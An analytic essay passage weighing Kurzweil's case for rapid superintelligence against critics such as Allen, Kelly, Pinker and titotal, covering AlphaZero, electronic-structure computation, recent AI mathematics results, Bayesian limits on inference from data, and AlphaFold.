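To order moves perfectly, a program would have to identify the best ones before searching for them, but good judgement helps it come closer. A program also needs judgement when it stops searching, because it has to estimate who is winning before the game ends. Experts wrote the rules for these estimates by hand in the strongest chess programs of 2016, giving points for pieces, pawn structure, king safety and other features. Nobody managed to write good enough rules for Go, according to *Learning to Play*, so Go programs had to learn their judgement.

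In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, applied the same kind of learning to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their program, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and random play.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability p for each legal move, along with an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program then searches by playing out lines from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it hasn't yet tried often. The search produces its own set of probabilities, π, which is usually a better guide than p because it comes from looking ahead. AlphaZero plays both sides of a whole game this way, and the rules determine the result, z. Training then adjusts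 the network to make

(z − v)² − π · log p

as small as possible. (The full formula has a third term that keeps the network's parameters small.) The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting results, and the second as its first guesses get closer to what the search found. The next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the computer chess champion of 2016. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish at a minute a move, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Extra thinking time helped AlphaZero more than it helped Stockfish.

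The formula for depth shows why a selective program can search so much further ahead. AlphaZero examined about 5 million positions in a minute. If it had spread them over all 35 moves at every turn, it would have searched about 4 moves ahead. A program that examined only three moves at every turn would search 14 moves ahead with the same number of positions.

AlphaZero still needed a lot of computing. Running its large neural network takes far more arithmetic than adding up Stockfish's handwritten points, and the researchers used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games. Some chess programmers objected to the match conditions, such as the single gigabyte of memory Stockfish had for storing positions. In 2020 Stockfish's developers made it much stronger by adding a small neural network while keeping its fast search. Kurzweil can fairly say that none of this would have been possible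 on the computers of 1997, but the computing only became that valuable once people had found a better way to use it.

The method also needs complete rules, because without them AlphaZero could not have learned the correct result of each practice game.

### Laws that cost too much to compute

Even when the rules are completely known, a computer may not be able to work out their consequences. Physicists have known the Schrödinger equation, which governs electrons in ordinary materials, since the 1920s, but no computer can solve it exactly for most materials.

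Engineers would like to calculate a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The width of the gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. If computers could predict it reliably, engineers could choose the best material before anyone had made it.

Every electron repels every other, so a program can't treat them one at a time and add up the results. It has to store a number for every arrangement of all the electrons. Suppose it divides space into a coarse grid, with 10 points along each of the three dimensions. One electron can be at any of 1,000 points, two electrons have 1,000² arrangements, and N electrons have 1,000^N. The basic unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons, so storing its exact state on this grid takes 10^84 numbers, more than the about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

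Each further electron multiplies the total by 1,000, so a decade of growth at Kurzweil's rate adds only one electron to what a computer can handle. At one bit per number, Lloyd's ultimate laptop could store the numbers for 10 electrons. The 10^90 bits that Lloyd allows for all the particles in the universe would be enough for 30. Because electrons are interchangeable, a program could avoid storing many of these numbers, but salt would still require more than 10^50 numbers.

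Computational complexity is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. When the work grows exponentially, as it does here and in chess, doubling a computer's speed adds a fixed amount to the size of problem it can solve in a given time. When the work grows as a fixed power of the size, doubling the speed multiplies that size by a fixed factor.

Physicists therefore look for approximations in which the amount of computation grows as a power of the number of electrons, N, rather than exponentially. The most common one, density functional theory, replaces the joint state of the electrons with their overall density, which takes only one number per grid point, but physicists then have to estimate how the electrons affect one another. The computation grows roughly as N³ in the simplest version and N⁴ in a more accurate method called GW. A computer that is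 a thousand times faster can handle 10 times as many electrons with the first method and 5.6 times as many with the second.

Running times that grow as a power of the number of electrons, N, can also become impractical. If the N³ method takes a minute for 100 electrons, it takes nearly two years for 10,000, while an N⁴ calculation that takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons would take 19,000 years. Neither method gives the exact answer. The simplest version often puts the band gap at half its true value or less. In 2006 Mark van Schilfgaarde and two colleagues published careful GW calculations that came much closer, but they were still off by about 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

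A superintelligence might find better approximations than these. The amount of computation an exact solution needs is a poor guide to how good an approximation can be. A problem that is very hard in general may also be manageable in the cases people care about. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of points. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every large set, and most experts doubt that there is one. Yet in 2006 a team found a route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest, although the number of possible routes has nearly 400,000 digits.

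Quantum computers might do better, because their parts obey the Schrödinger equation. It takes 2^n numbers to write down the joint state of n quantum bits, so about 280 of them could hold the state that needs 10^84 numbers on an ordinary computer. They would have to work almost without errors, and getting them into the right state can be a hard problem. Quantum computers also don't speed up everything this much. To search a list with no useful structure, they need about the square root of the usual number of steps. This can give a one-time doubling of the depth of a search, as perfect pruning does in chess.

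Computers will therefore probably get much better at predicting the properties of materials. But some useful properties may have no approximation that takes little computation, and intelligence cannot create one if none exists. Real crystals also contain impurities, which somebody has to measure before a program can account for them.

### Mathematics without a laboratory

Mathematics is a cleaner test because mathematicians need no laboratory and a valid proof settles a question for good. In principle, a computer could find any proof by listing all valid chains of deductions, shortest first. The number of chains grows exponentially with their length, so this method is hopeless for most interesting theorems. Recent AI systems instead learn to judge which steps to try, and they have improved quickly.

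The research group Epoch AI tests AI systems on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with definite answers. According to QbitAI, a Chinese technology publication, the best score when the set appeared in July 2025 was about 5%. Epoch later corrected the problems and cut them from 50 to 43. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared that the set could no longer be used to distinguish the best systems. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows seventyfold per decade, it grows only about 1.6-fold in 14 months. Cheaper computing therefore explains little of the improvement, and most of it must have come from bigger budgets and better methods.

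Test problems have known answers, and early claims that AI had found new answers were unreliable. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes one such claim from October 2025. An OpenAI manager wrote that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" there only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed.

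The next claims were harder to check. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that require complete proofs. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review.

By August the evidence was much stronger. OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each unsolved for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that the company also published all ten proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry", but these proofs had no such gaps. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the model generated the mathematical arguments and that company staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions. Axios'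 *AI is changing math* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances.

A successful check in Lean rules out logical errors. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, and that the result is new and worth having.

In September OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have well-behaved solutions and carries a $1 million prize. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge,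 allege that OpenAI accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies this. If they are right, some of the intelligence in the solution came from people.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, and that most results came from one fixed procedure that used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. If each group answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about 9% of the problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which would show that certain problems are too hard to solve even approximately.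 It also reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted on the release has not endorsed the findings.

The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one affected the other two, and it revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half the results were released without full verification. Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In the Information Age article, a mathematician writes that a senior colleague looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor.

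Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, or roughly 150 results if each group has one main result. Even if every other claim in the collection failed, and some of the 150 were already known or badly stated, computers would still have answered many open mathematical questions. These results and the ten August proofs are the best evidence for Kurzweil's second premise, at least for problems that need no experiments.

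### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review that software would hold back the progress Kurzweil forecast. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their argument that human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware. Programmers could get that software by understanding the brain scientifically, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these approaches was likely to succeed by 2045.

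Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of such arguments, quotes them as saying that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, so each advance makes the next one harder. Progress in understanding the brain also depends on slow laboratory work and unpredictable insights, so they saw no reason to expect it to accelerate along with computer chips. They concluded that nobody could write the software for the Singularity without a deep understanding of cognition.

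Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month. He again cited the small size of the genome, and argued that the brain repeats the same patterns of circuitry many times, so there was less to understand than Allen had estimated. He also denied that software improves slowly, citing a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors made the solution roughly 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms made it roughly 43,000 times faster again. He then pointed to Watson, an IBM program that had just beaten the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with knowledge it got by reading 200 million pages of text.

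In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) went further and argued that the Singularity doesn't require understanding at all, because scanning technology lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this argument. A scan shows how the parts of a brain fit together, but a programmer also has to know how each part behaves to make a working model.

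AI developers took the third route and built something new. Their neural networks are only loosely based on biology, yet some can now write proofs. That counts heavily against Allen and Greaves, who thought capable software required a deep theory of cognition. They also expected the complexity brake to slow AI research itself, but so far it has not noticeably done so.

It also counts against part of Kurzweil's position, since reverse-engineering the brain contributed little to these systems. His example of Watson was a better guide, because it showed a machine picking up knowledge by reading. AI Impacts had complained that Allen didn't measure how fast the research was moving or how far it had to go, so his argument couldn't be used to predict what would happen by a particular date.

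The complexity brake may still hold in neuroscience, where a complete account of the brain remains distant. It may also apply to the study of AI systems. Developers can train these systems but cannot explain in detail how the systems reach an answer, and they rely largely on experiments to find out which designs work.

### Kelly's objection that intelligence is not one scale

In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, each with its own scale, so one mind can't simply have more of it than another. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. He writes that people who forecast superintelligence tend to picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, with a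 mouse near the bottom, a genius higher up and a machine off the top of the chart. In Kelly's view, machines will be better than people at some kinds of thinking and worse at others, and "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.

Kelly is right that there is no agreed unit of intelligence, which is awkward for anyone who says it will grow a millionfold. But machines can change the world without beating people on one overall scale, as long as they are better at the particular abilities a job requires. Stockfish, for example, plays chess better than any person, though it can do nothing else.

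Kelly also wrote that he could find no evidence of AI improving exponentially. He asked Kurzweil for some, and Kurzweil answered that AI improves by levels. Each new level needs exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms, he said, "so we can expect to add levels linearly". Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion.

Kurzweil's answer fits the formula for search depth, where a thousandfold increase in speed always adds the same number of moves. Whether that counts as exponential improvement depends on what we measure. A chess program's speed can grow exponentially while its depth grows by two moves a decade, and its results against a given opponent may go from losing every game to winning every game within a few years. If nobody has a measure of intelligence, as Kelly says, then he can't show that it fails to grow exponentially, nor can Kurzweil show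 that it does.

Kelly also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind will always lose to specialised ones at their own tasks. AlphaZero is a partial counterexample, because one general method beat programs that experts had tuned for years to play chess or shogi. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, so each finished player was a specialist. OpenAI's unreleased model is broader, with results in algebra, geometry, number theory and logic, though these are all branches of mathematics.

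He also doubts that intelligence can grow without limit, and asks why humans couldn't already be close to the maximum. Humans clearly weren't close to it in chess and Go. For other abilities, nobody knows where the limit is, and the band-gap calculations suggest that it may differ greatly between problems.

His last objection would apply even to a machine that beat people at every kind of thinking. He argues that such a machine still could not work out how cells age by reading everything biologists have published, because much of the information it needed would be missing.

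## Why thinking cannot replace observation

Kelly had made this last objection at greater length in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay in The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence can solve problems without experiments, and he thinks Kurzweil's third premise depends on it. If Kelly is right, a machine that proves theorems better than any mathematician could still learn about living cells only as fast as somebody can observe them.

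### Kelly's case against thinkism

Kelly agrees with Kurzweil that people could build an intelligence smarter than themselves. He sees nothing in physics or in the human mind that would stop them, and he thinks it could happen long before 2045. He supposes that such an intelligence appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and predicts that "not much" will happen the next day.

Enthusiasts for the Singularity expected much more. In one of their scenarios, quoted by Kelly, the new machine absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours. In a few more hours it works out how artificial proteins fold, then emails orders to laboratories that make them. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier, and when somebody mixes them they assemble into a tiny device that can build better ones. In this scenario the slowest step is the delivery, and every protein folds as predicted,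 so nobody has to order another batch. AI systems have since become good at predicting how proteins fold, but they learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring.

Kelly says the scenario confuses intelligence with work. The data that biologists lack have to come from experiments, he argues, and thinking about what an experiment might show is no substitute for doing it. He therefore rejects another enthusiast's remark that humans could probably overcome the remaining difficulties themselves with "hundreds of years to think about it". If the remark were true, the scenario would be fairly reasonable, because that thinking would take only a few hours at the millionfold speed Kurzweil imagines.

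Experiments on living things also take calendar time. The heart drug's effect on survival, for example, takes five years to measure. Kelly adds that fast simulations of cells don't remove the wait, because somebody has to check them against real cells, whose processes take as long as ever.

Kelly writes that without a particle collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles. That is too strong, because smarter physicists might find things in existing data that everyone else had missed. But the Higgs boson illustrates his point. Theorists predicted the particle in 1964, but their theory did not fix its mass. Physicists learned the mass in 2012, after the Large Hadron Collider had produced enough Higgs bosons to measure it.

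Kelly has no doubt that superintelligence would speed up science, as ordinary computers already have, and he expects it to ask questions that no human would. But he denies that the great discoveries would follow within a day or a year. He gives no figure for the speed-up, so his essay doesn't support its opening promise that readers needn't worry about the Singularity in their lifetimes.

Kurzweil also treats two different limits on discovery as one. Slow experiments are a practical problem that better equipment might reduce, but missing information is a logical problem that faster thinking cannot reduce.

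### Pinker and the thousandfold Einstein

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), adapted in Popular Science as *We’re told to fear robots*. He contrasts real minds with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle and calculates the entire future from the laws of physics. Unlike the demon, a real mind has to learn about the world one subject at a time, by proposing explanations and testing them against reality, so "understanding does not obey Moore's Law". Pinker's essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* adds that the pace of events in the physical world governs how fast this cycle can run.

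AI systems now prove theorems, so Pinker's claim there, that AI could handle only problems that required no stepwise or abstract reasoning, is out of date. His point about testing doesn't depend on that claim, because even a perfect reasoner would need something to test its explanations against.

Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, makes the disagreement more precise with a thought experiment in which a computer simulates Albert Einstein's brain at a thousand times its natural speed, starting with everything Einstein knew about physics in 1904. Aaronson expects it to discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a few days later. These times are about right, since Einstein published the theories in 1905 and 1915, and a decade at a thousandfold speed lasts less than four days.

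Pinker replied that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster hardly helps. Aaronson convincingly answers that the simulated Einstein already has the real one's talent for finding the promising theories, and the extra speed is in addition to that talent.

Pinker's other reply is harder to answer. He wrote that scientists can't deduce everything from a "silicon armchair", because data accumulate at a rate set by the world. Aaronson had already accepted that his simulated Einstein would have to wait for human physicists to do the experiments it proposed. If it ran a thousand times faster than a human mind, a year's wait for a solar eclipse would feel like a thousand years. It could work so quickly at first only because the physics of 1904 already included a century of experiments on electricity, magnetism and light,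 and the physics of 1604 would have helped it much less.

The real Einstein spent his last decades looking for a unified theory of physics. *Einstein-Years* (2022), a blog post by the theoretical physicist 4gravitons, argues that he made no useful progress because one person's background and interests are limited. It suggests that a simulated population of scientists that kept producing new geniuses would avoid this problem. 4gravitons also notes that a century of work by many physicists produced the Standard Model, the current theory of subatomic particles. But those physicists also had a century of new particle experiments, so their success doesn't show what a crowd of Einsteins could do without new data.

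### A message from the stars

The strongest case against Kelly and Pinker is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist best known for warning about superintelligence. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 on today's scale, and Einsteins are a thousand times more common. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and eventually spell out 4,194,304 bits that seem to form a picture. After years of study, the world's best minds are left with two theories. One treats the picture as a view of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules.

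Ten years later the stars send a second picture, and later a third. People gradually work out the physics of the universe the pictures come from. They also discover that its inhabitants are slow and not very bright, and that humanity is living inside their computer. Humanity then thinks for half a billion years, which is about three days for the aliens, and takes control.

The aliens represent humans, and the humans represent a superintelligence. Yudkowsky argues that people, even Einstein, waste most of the information in what they see. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity a serious hypothesis by the third frame, though it might not rank it above Newton's theory. It might guess general relativity from the first frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends.

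Yudkowsky has a good answer to one of Pinker's arguments. Pinker says that even big data is finite, and Yudkowsky replies that a finite limit can still be enormous, like the power of a supernova. About four million bits could single out one possibility among 2^4,194,304, if every bit helped to answer the question. The basic equations of known physics fit on a page or two.

But Yudkowsky accepts two limits: an observer can't expect one more bit to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Because of these limits, the physicists in his story have to wait for data. A planet of geniuses thinks for years but can't decide between the five-dimensional theory and the cellular automaton. The first 128 bits of the second picture settle the question, because the objects have moved in a way that fits five dimensions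 and looks like none of the automata. After the third picture, the physicists have to make a major change to their equations.

### Two hypotheses that predict the same video

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes this limit exact. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and some data D,

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)].

The left side is the posterior odds, or how much more probable H₁ is than H₂ after seeing the data. The first bracket on the right is the prior odds, the same comparison before seeing the data. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better H₁ predicts the data than H₂. If someone gives a theory odds of 1 to 10, and then sees data that it predicts 100 times better than its rival, the odds become 10 to 1 in its favour.

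If two hypotheses predict the data equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the data don't change the odds between them, however fast the computer is.

Two hypotheses could explain why an apple falls. One is Newton's law of gravity, in which every mass attracts every other, and the other is a constant downward force that gives all objects the same acceleration. Under Newton's law, the apple accelerates slightly more as it nears the Earth's centre. The centre is about 6,370 kilometres away, so over a one-metre fall the Earth's pull increases by only one part in three million. By the end of the fall, the apple is about 50 nanometres lower than it would be under the constant force. If a webcam spreads that metre over 1,000 pixels, the difference is one twenty-thousandth of a pixel, so the two hypotheses predict the same video.

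A program would need at least four frames to check whether the acceleration was constant. It could calculate an acceleration from three heights at equal intervals, but any three heights fit some constant acceleration perfectly.

In a 2023 critique of Yudkowsky's example, a blogger called titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, listed other explanations for the fall. The ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might have some unseen property like electric charge. The camera might also be on a spaceship that is accelerating steadily. Einstein based general relativity on the principle that someone in a small closed room can't tell gravity from steady acceleration, which implies that someone watching a short webcam video can't either.

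The blade of grass is no more help. For a blade that sticks out sideways and bends slightly under its own weight, engineers calculate the droop at the tip as

wL⁴ / (8S),

where L is the blade's length, w its weight per unit length and S its stiffness. A picture can show the droop and perhaps the length, but weight and stiffness appear only as a ratio. A blade that is twice as stiff, on a planet with twice the gravity, has exactly the same shape. As titotal points out, a webcam can't see what gives the grass its stiffness or how dense it is.

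### Two apples and a lead ball

Two apples falling side by side might seem a better test, because under Newton's law they should also pull each other together. If each has a mass of 0.1 kilograms and their centres are half a metre apart, the force between them is

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing by the mass of an apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. Starting from rest, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres towards the other in ten seconds, roughly the width of a dozen atoms. The example comes from a post by titotal, which gives an acceleration about ten times too small, apparently because it doesn't divide by the apple's mass. In empty space, the apples would meet after about 29 hours, not the five days given in the post. The error doesn't affect the argument, because a webcam couldn't detect a movement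 of 1.3 nanometres either.

In practice the webcam would have much less than ten seconds, because an apple falls one metre in 0.45 seconds. In that time the gap between the two apples shrinks by about 5 picometres, a small fraction of the width of an atom.

An observer could film many falls and average the measurements. Suppose two hypotheses' predictions differ by a distance δ, and each measurement has a random error of typical size σ. If the errors follow a bell curve, each measurement adds on average δ²/(2σ²) to the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the true hypothesis. If δ is 5.4 picometres and σ is a hundredth of a millimetre, which is optimistic for a webcam, it takes about 20 trillion falls to get from even odds to 20 to 1. At one fall a second, that is roughly 640,000 years.

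Even then the result would be worthless unless the errors were completely random, because averaging can't remove an error that is the same every time. Two apples falling together disturb the air between them, which may consistently push them together or apart by far more than 5 picometres. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the attraction between the apples.

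In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory. He hung a wooden rod about 1.8 metres long from a thin wire, with a small lead ball at each end, and placed a lead ball of about 158 kilograms near each small one. The wire supported the rod against the Earth's pull but twisted easily, so a tiny sideways force could turn the rod. The heavy balls attracted the small ones with roughly 60,000 times the force between the two apples, but this was still only about one fifty-millionth of a small ball's weight. The ends of the rod moved about 4 millimetres. Cavendish kept the apparatus in a closed box inside a closed building and read it through telescopes from outside, so that his body heat wouldn't stir the air.

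Cavendish could have learned almost nothing about this force from the falling apples. titotal goes further and argues that the video is evidence against Newton's law, because it shows two masses failing to attract each other. That depends on what the observer already knows. If the observer knows how weak gravity is, Newton's law predicts no visible attraction, so the video isn't evidence against it. An observer who doesn't know this might give the force an even chance of being strong enough to see, in which case the video halves the odds that Newton's law is true.

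### When simplicity decides

Yudkowsky's defenders reasonably object that he said only that a superintelligence would consider general relativity, perhaps without thinking it the most likely theory. titotal reads him as claiming that the superintelligence would give the theory a fairly high probability, but admits that the passage can be read in other ways. A superintelligence that knew plenty of geometry could write down Einstein's equations, but also a vast number of others.

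It can be useful to have the right theory among the candidates before making an observation. When the US Navy launched an atomic clock on a satellite in 1977, some of the people involved doubted that the clock would run fast by the amount relativity predicts. The engineers included a device to correct for the effect but left it switched off. After about three weeks, the clock's readings agreed with relativity to within about 1%. Having the theory in advance let the engineers prepare for both possibilities, but they learned which was right from the clock's readings.

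Yudkowsky's defenders can also appeal to the prior odds. When the likelihood ratio is 1, the prior odds determine which theory is more probable, and simpler theories may deserve better odds. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that considers every hypothesis a computer could run and gives simpler ones more weight. In the usual version, a hypothesis whose shortest program is n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a theory whose program is ten bits shorter than its rival's starts with odds of 1,024 to 1. No real computer can fully carry out the scheme, but it is a useful standard for judging how much a mind could infer with unlimited computing.

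A constant force seems to be the simplest explanation for a falling apple, because it requires only one number. Newton's law requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in the picture. But a cleverer mind might realise that apples are made of something, that light obeys laws too, and that a few deep principles could explain everything in the picture more briefly than a separate rule for each part. It might then find general relativity more natural than Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly across empty space. Einstein was confident in his theory before the eclipse observations of 1919 supported it.

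But Einstein had reasons that the mind behind the webcam lacks. General relativity grew out of special relativity, which grew out of the laws of electricity and magnetism. Physicists had learned those laws from decades of experiments with wires and magnets. Simple theories are also often wrong. Johannes Kepler first tried to fit the orbit of Mars with a circle, but his best attempt disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. He gave up the circle and eventually found that the orbit is an ellipse.

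In the post, titotal also asks readers to look for general relativity in a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Einstein's theory of gravity nor Newton's. A superintelligence might suspect this and try to reason about the people who made the pictures, but it would be guessing about a world it had never seen.

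Real AI systems have also had trouble finding Newton's law, though for a different reason. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network that accurately predicted the positions of planets over long orbits. When they tested what law of gravity the network's behaviour implied, they got a different law for each slice of the data. Orbits contain far better evidence about gravity than falling apples do, so the problem here was the learning rather than the evidence. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates the cause by looking at the network's inductive biases, the assumptions a learner brings to its data, which act much like prior odds in Bayes' rule. The experiment is weak evidence about a superintelligence, but it shows that a machine can make excellent predictions without finding the law behind them.

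### Starting with everything people have already measured

A real superintelligence would have the scientific literature to start from, including Cavendish's results and everything since, rather than just three frames of video. titotal accepts this, and expects that an AI with the same experimental results people had would reach the laws of physics far faster than they did.

Yudkowsky's complaint about wasted evidence is strongest here. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning faster than Newton's law could explain. He put the excess at 38 arcseconds a century, the figure titotal gives, and later astronomers corrected it to 43. Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity predicts 43. The evidence had been available for more than half a century, but nobody could know that it favoured general relativity until somebody had developed the theory and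 done the calculation. More intelligence could have shortened the wait. A faster computer can likewise help by working out what a theory predicts about existing data.

Mercury's orbit alone didn't settle whether general relativity was right. Le Verrier had suggested that an undiscovered planet was pulling on Mercury, and a planet with the right mass and orbit would also account for the 43 arcseconds. Astronomers had to look for the planet, which they never found. In 1919 they also measured how far the Sun bends passing starlight. General relativity predicts 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge, twice the Newtonian prediction, and astronomers needed telescopes, cameras and a total eclipse to test this.

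Kelly's claim about reading also needs qualifying. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist with no medical training, noticed that one group of papers described how fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while another described poor blood flow in Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which fingers turn white and numb in the cold. The two groups hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help patients with the condition, and a small trial published three years later found that it helped some of them. A machine that had read every paper might find thousands of such connections, but it would still need trials to find out which were real, since a plausible connection between two sets of papers is often wrong.

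Developers have built a small version of Aaronson's experiment with *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a language model trained on about 22 billion word fragments of text written before 1900. In further training, it had to explain why nineteenth-century physics can't account for observations such as radioactive decay and the way light knocks electrons out of metal. The developers supplied these observations, knowing from later history which ones mattered. Nobody could do that for an AI working on today's physics, and for some questions the decisive observation may not have been made yet.

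Dark matter is probably one of these questions. Astronomers infer from the motions of stars and galaxies that most of the matter in the universe is invisible. Physicists have proposed candidate particles whose masses differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. Many of these candidates predict the same motions, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them from that evidence is about 1. A superintelligence might find an overlooked clue in old data or suggest a better detector. If there is no such clue, somebody will have to build the detector and see whether it detects anything.

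## What recent AI results show in biology, chemistry and medicine

Biologists and chemists have spent decades filling databases with more measurements than anyone could read, and AI systems now learn from those measurements. Kurzweil's third premise requires that greater intelligence can turn existing data into new knowledge almost without delay. If it can, it should do so in these fields sooner than in the search for dark matter.

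### Protein folding and fifty years of measurements

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from DNA quite easily, but measuring the shape can take months or years. They usually have to purify the protein, get it to form crystals, and work out where its atoms are from how the crystals scatter X-rays.

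A computer can't find a protein's shape by trying every possibility. If each link in a chain of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about six more links in the same time. In his essay on thinkism, Kelly quotes a scenario in which a superintelligence nevertheless solves the problem for artificial proteins "in a few more hours".

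DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting protein structure for single natural chains in 2020. That year it entered CASP, a contest in which programs predict structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published. Its median error for the backbone of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, while the next best program's was 2.8. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

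AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape by comparing the protein with its relatives in other species, not by simulating folding. It looks for pairs of amino acids that tend to change together, which is a sign that they touch. Its accuracy drops sharply when it finds fewer than about 30 relatives. It learned to predict shapes from these patterns using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. The main training took about 11 days. The archive opened in 1971 with seven structures and had about 170,000 by 2020. Measuring those structures again would cost about $17 billion, at the figure of about $100,000 each that the archive's managers have used.

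Kelly's critics could reply that nobody has shown the data were necessary. In 2011, D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate 12 small proteins, none longer than 80 amino acids, and most of them folded into the right shape. But the researchers relied on formulas for the forces between atoms that chemists had adjusted to fit laboratory measurements. A superintelligence might find a way to do without the archive, but the only known method that works quickly for large proteins depends on it.

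After AlphaFold 2 had learned from the archive, DeepMind used it to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which it had released by 2022. That was over a thousand times as many as experimenters had measured. The predictions also help biologists find new members of a protein family. Biologists normally search for similar sequences, which fails when the sequences have drifted too far apart. The Innovative Genomics Institute, a research centre in California, reports that AlphaFold 2 structures, combined with older software, were the key to finding unknown Cas13 enzymes, relatives of the proteins used in gene editing. These results favour Kurzweil, since more computing produced more knowledge from the same measurements.

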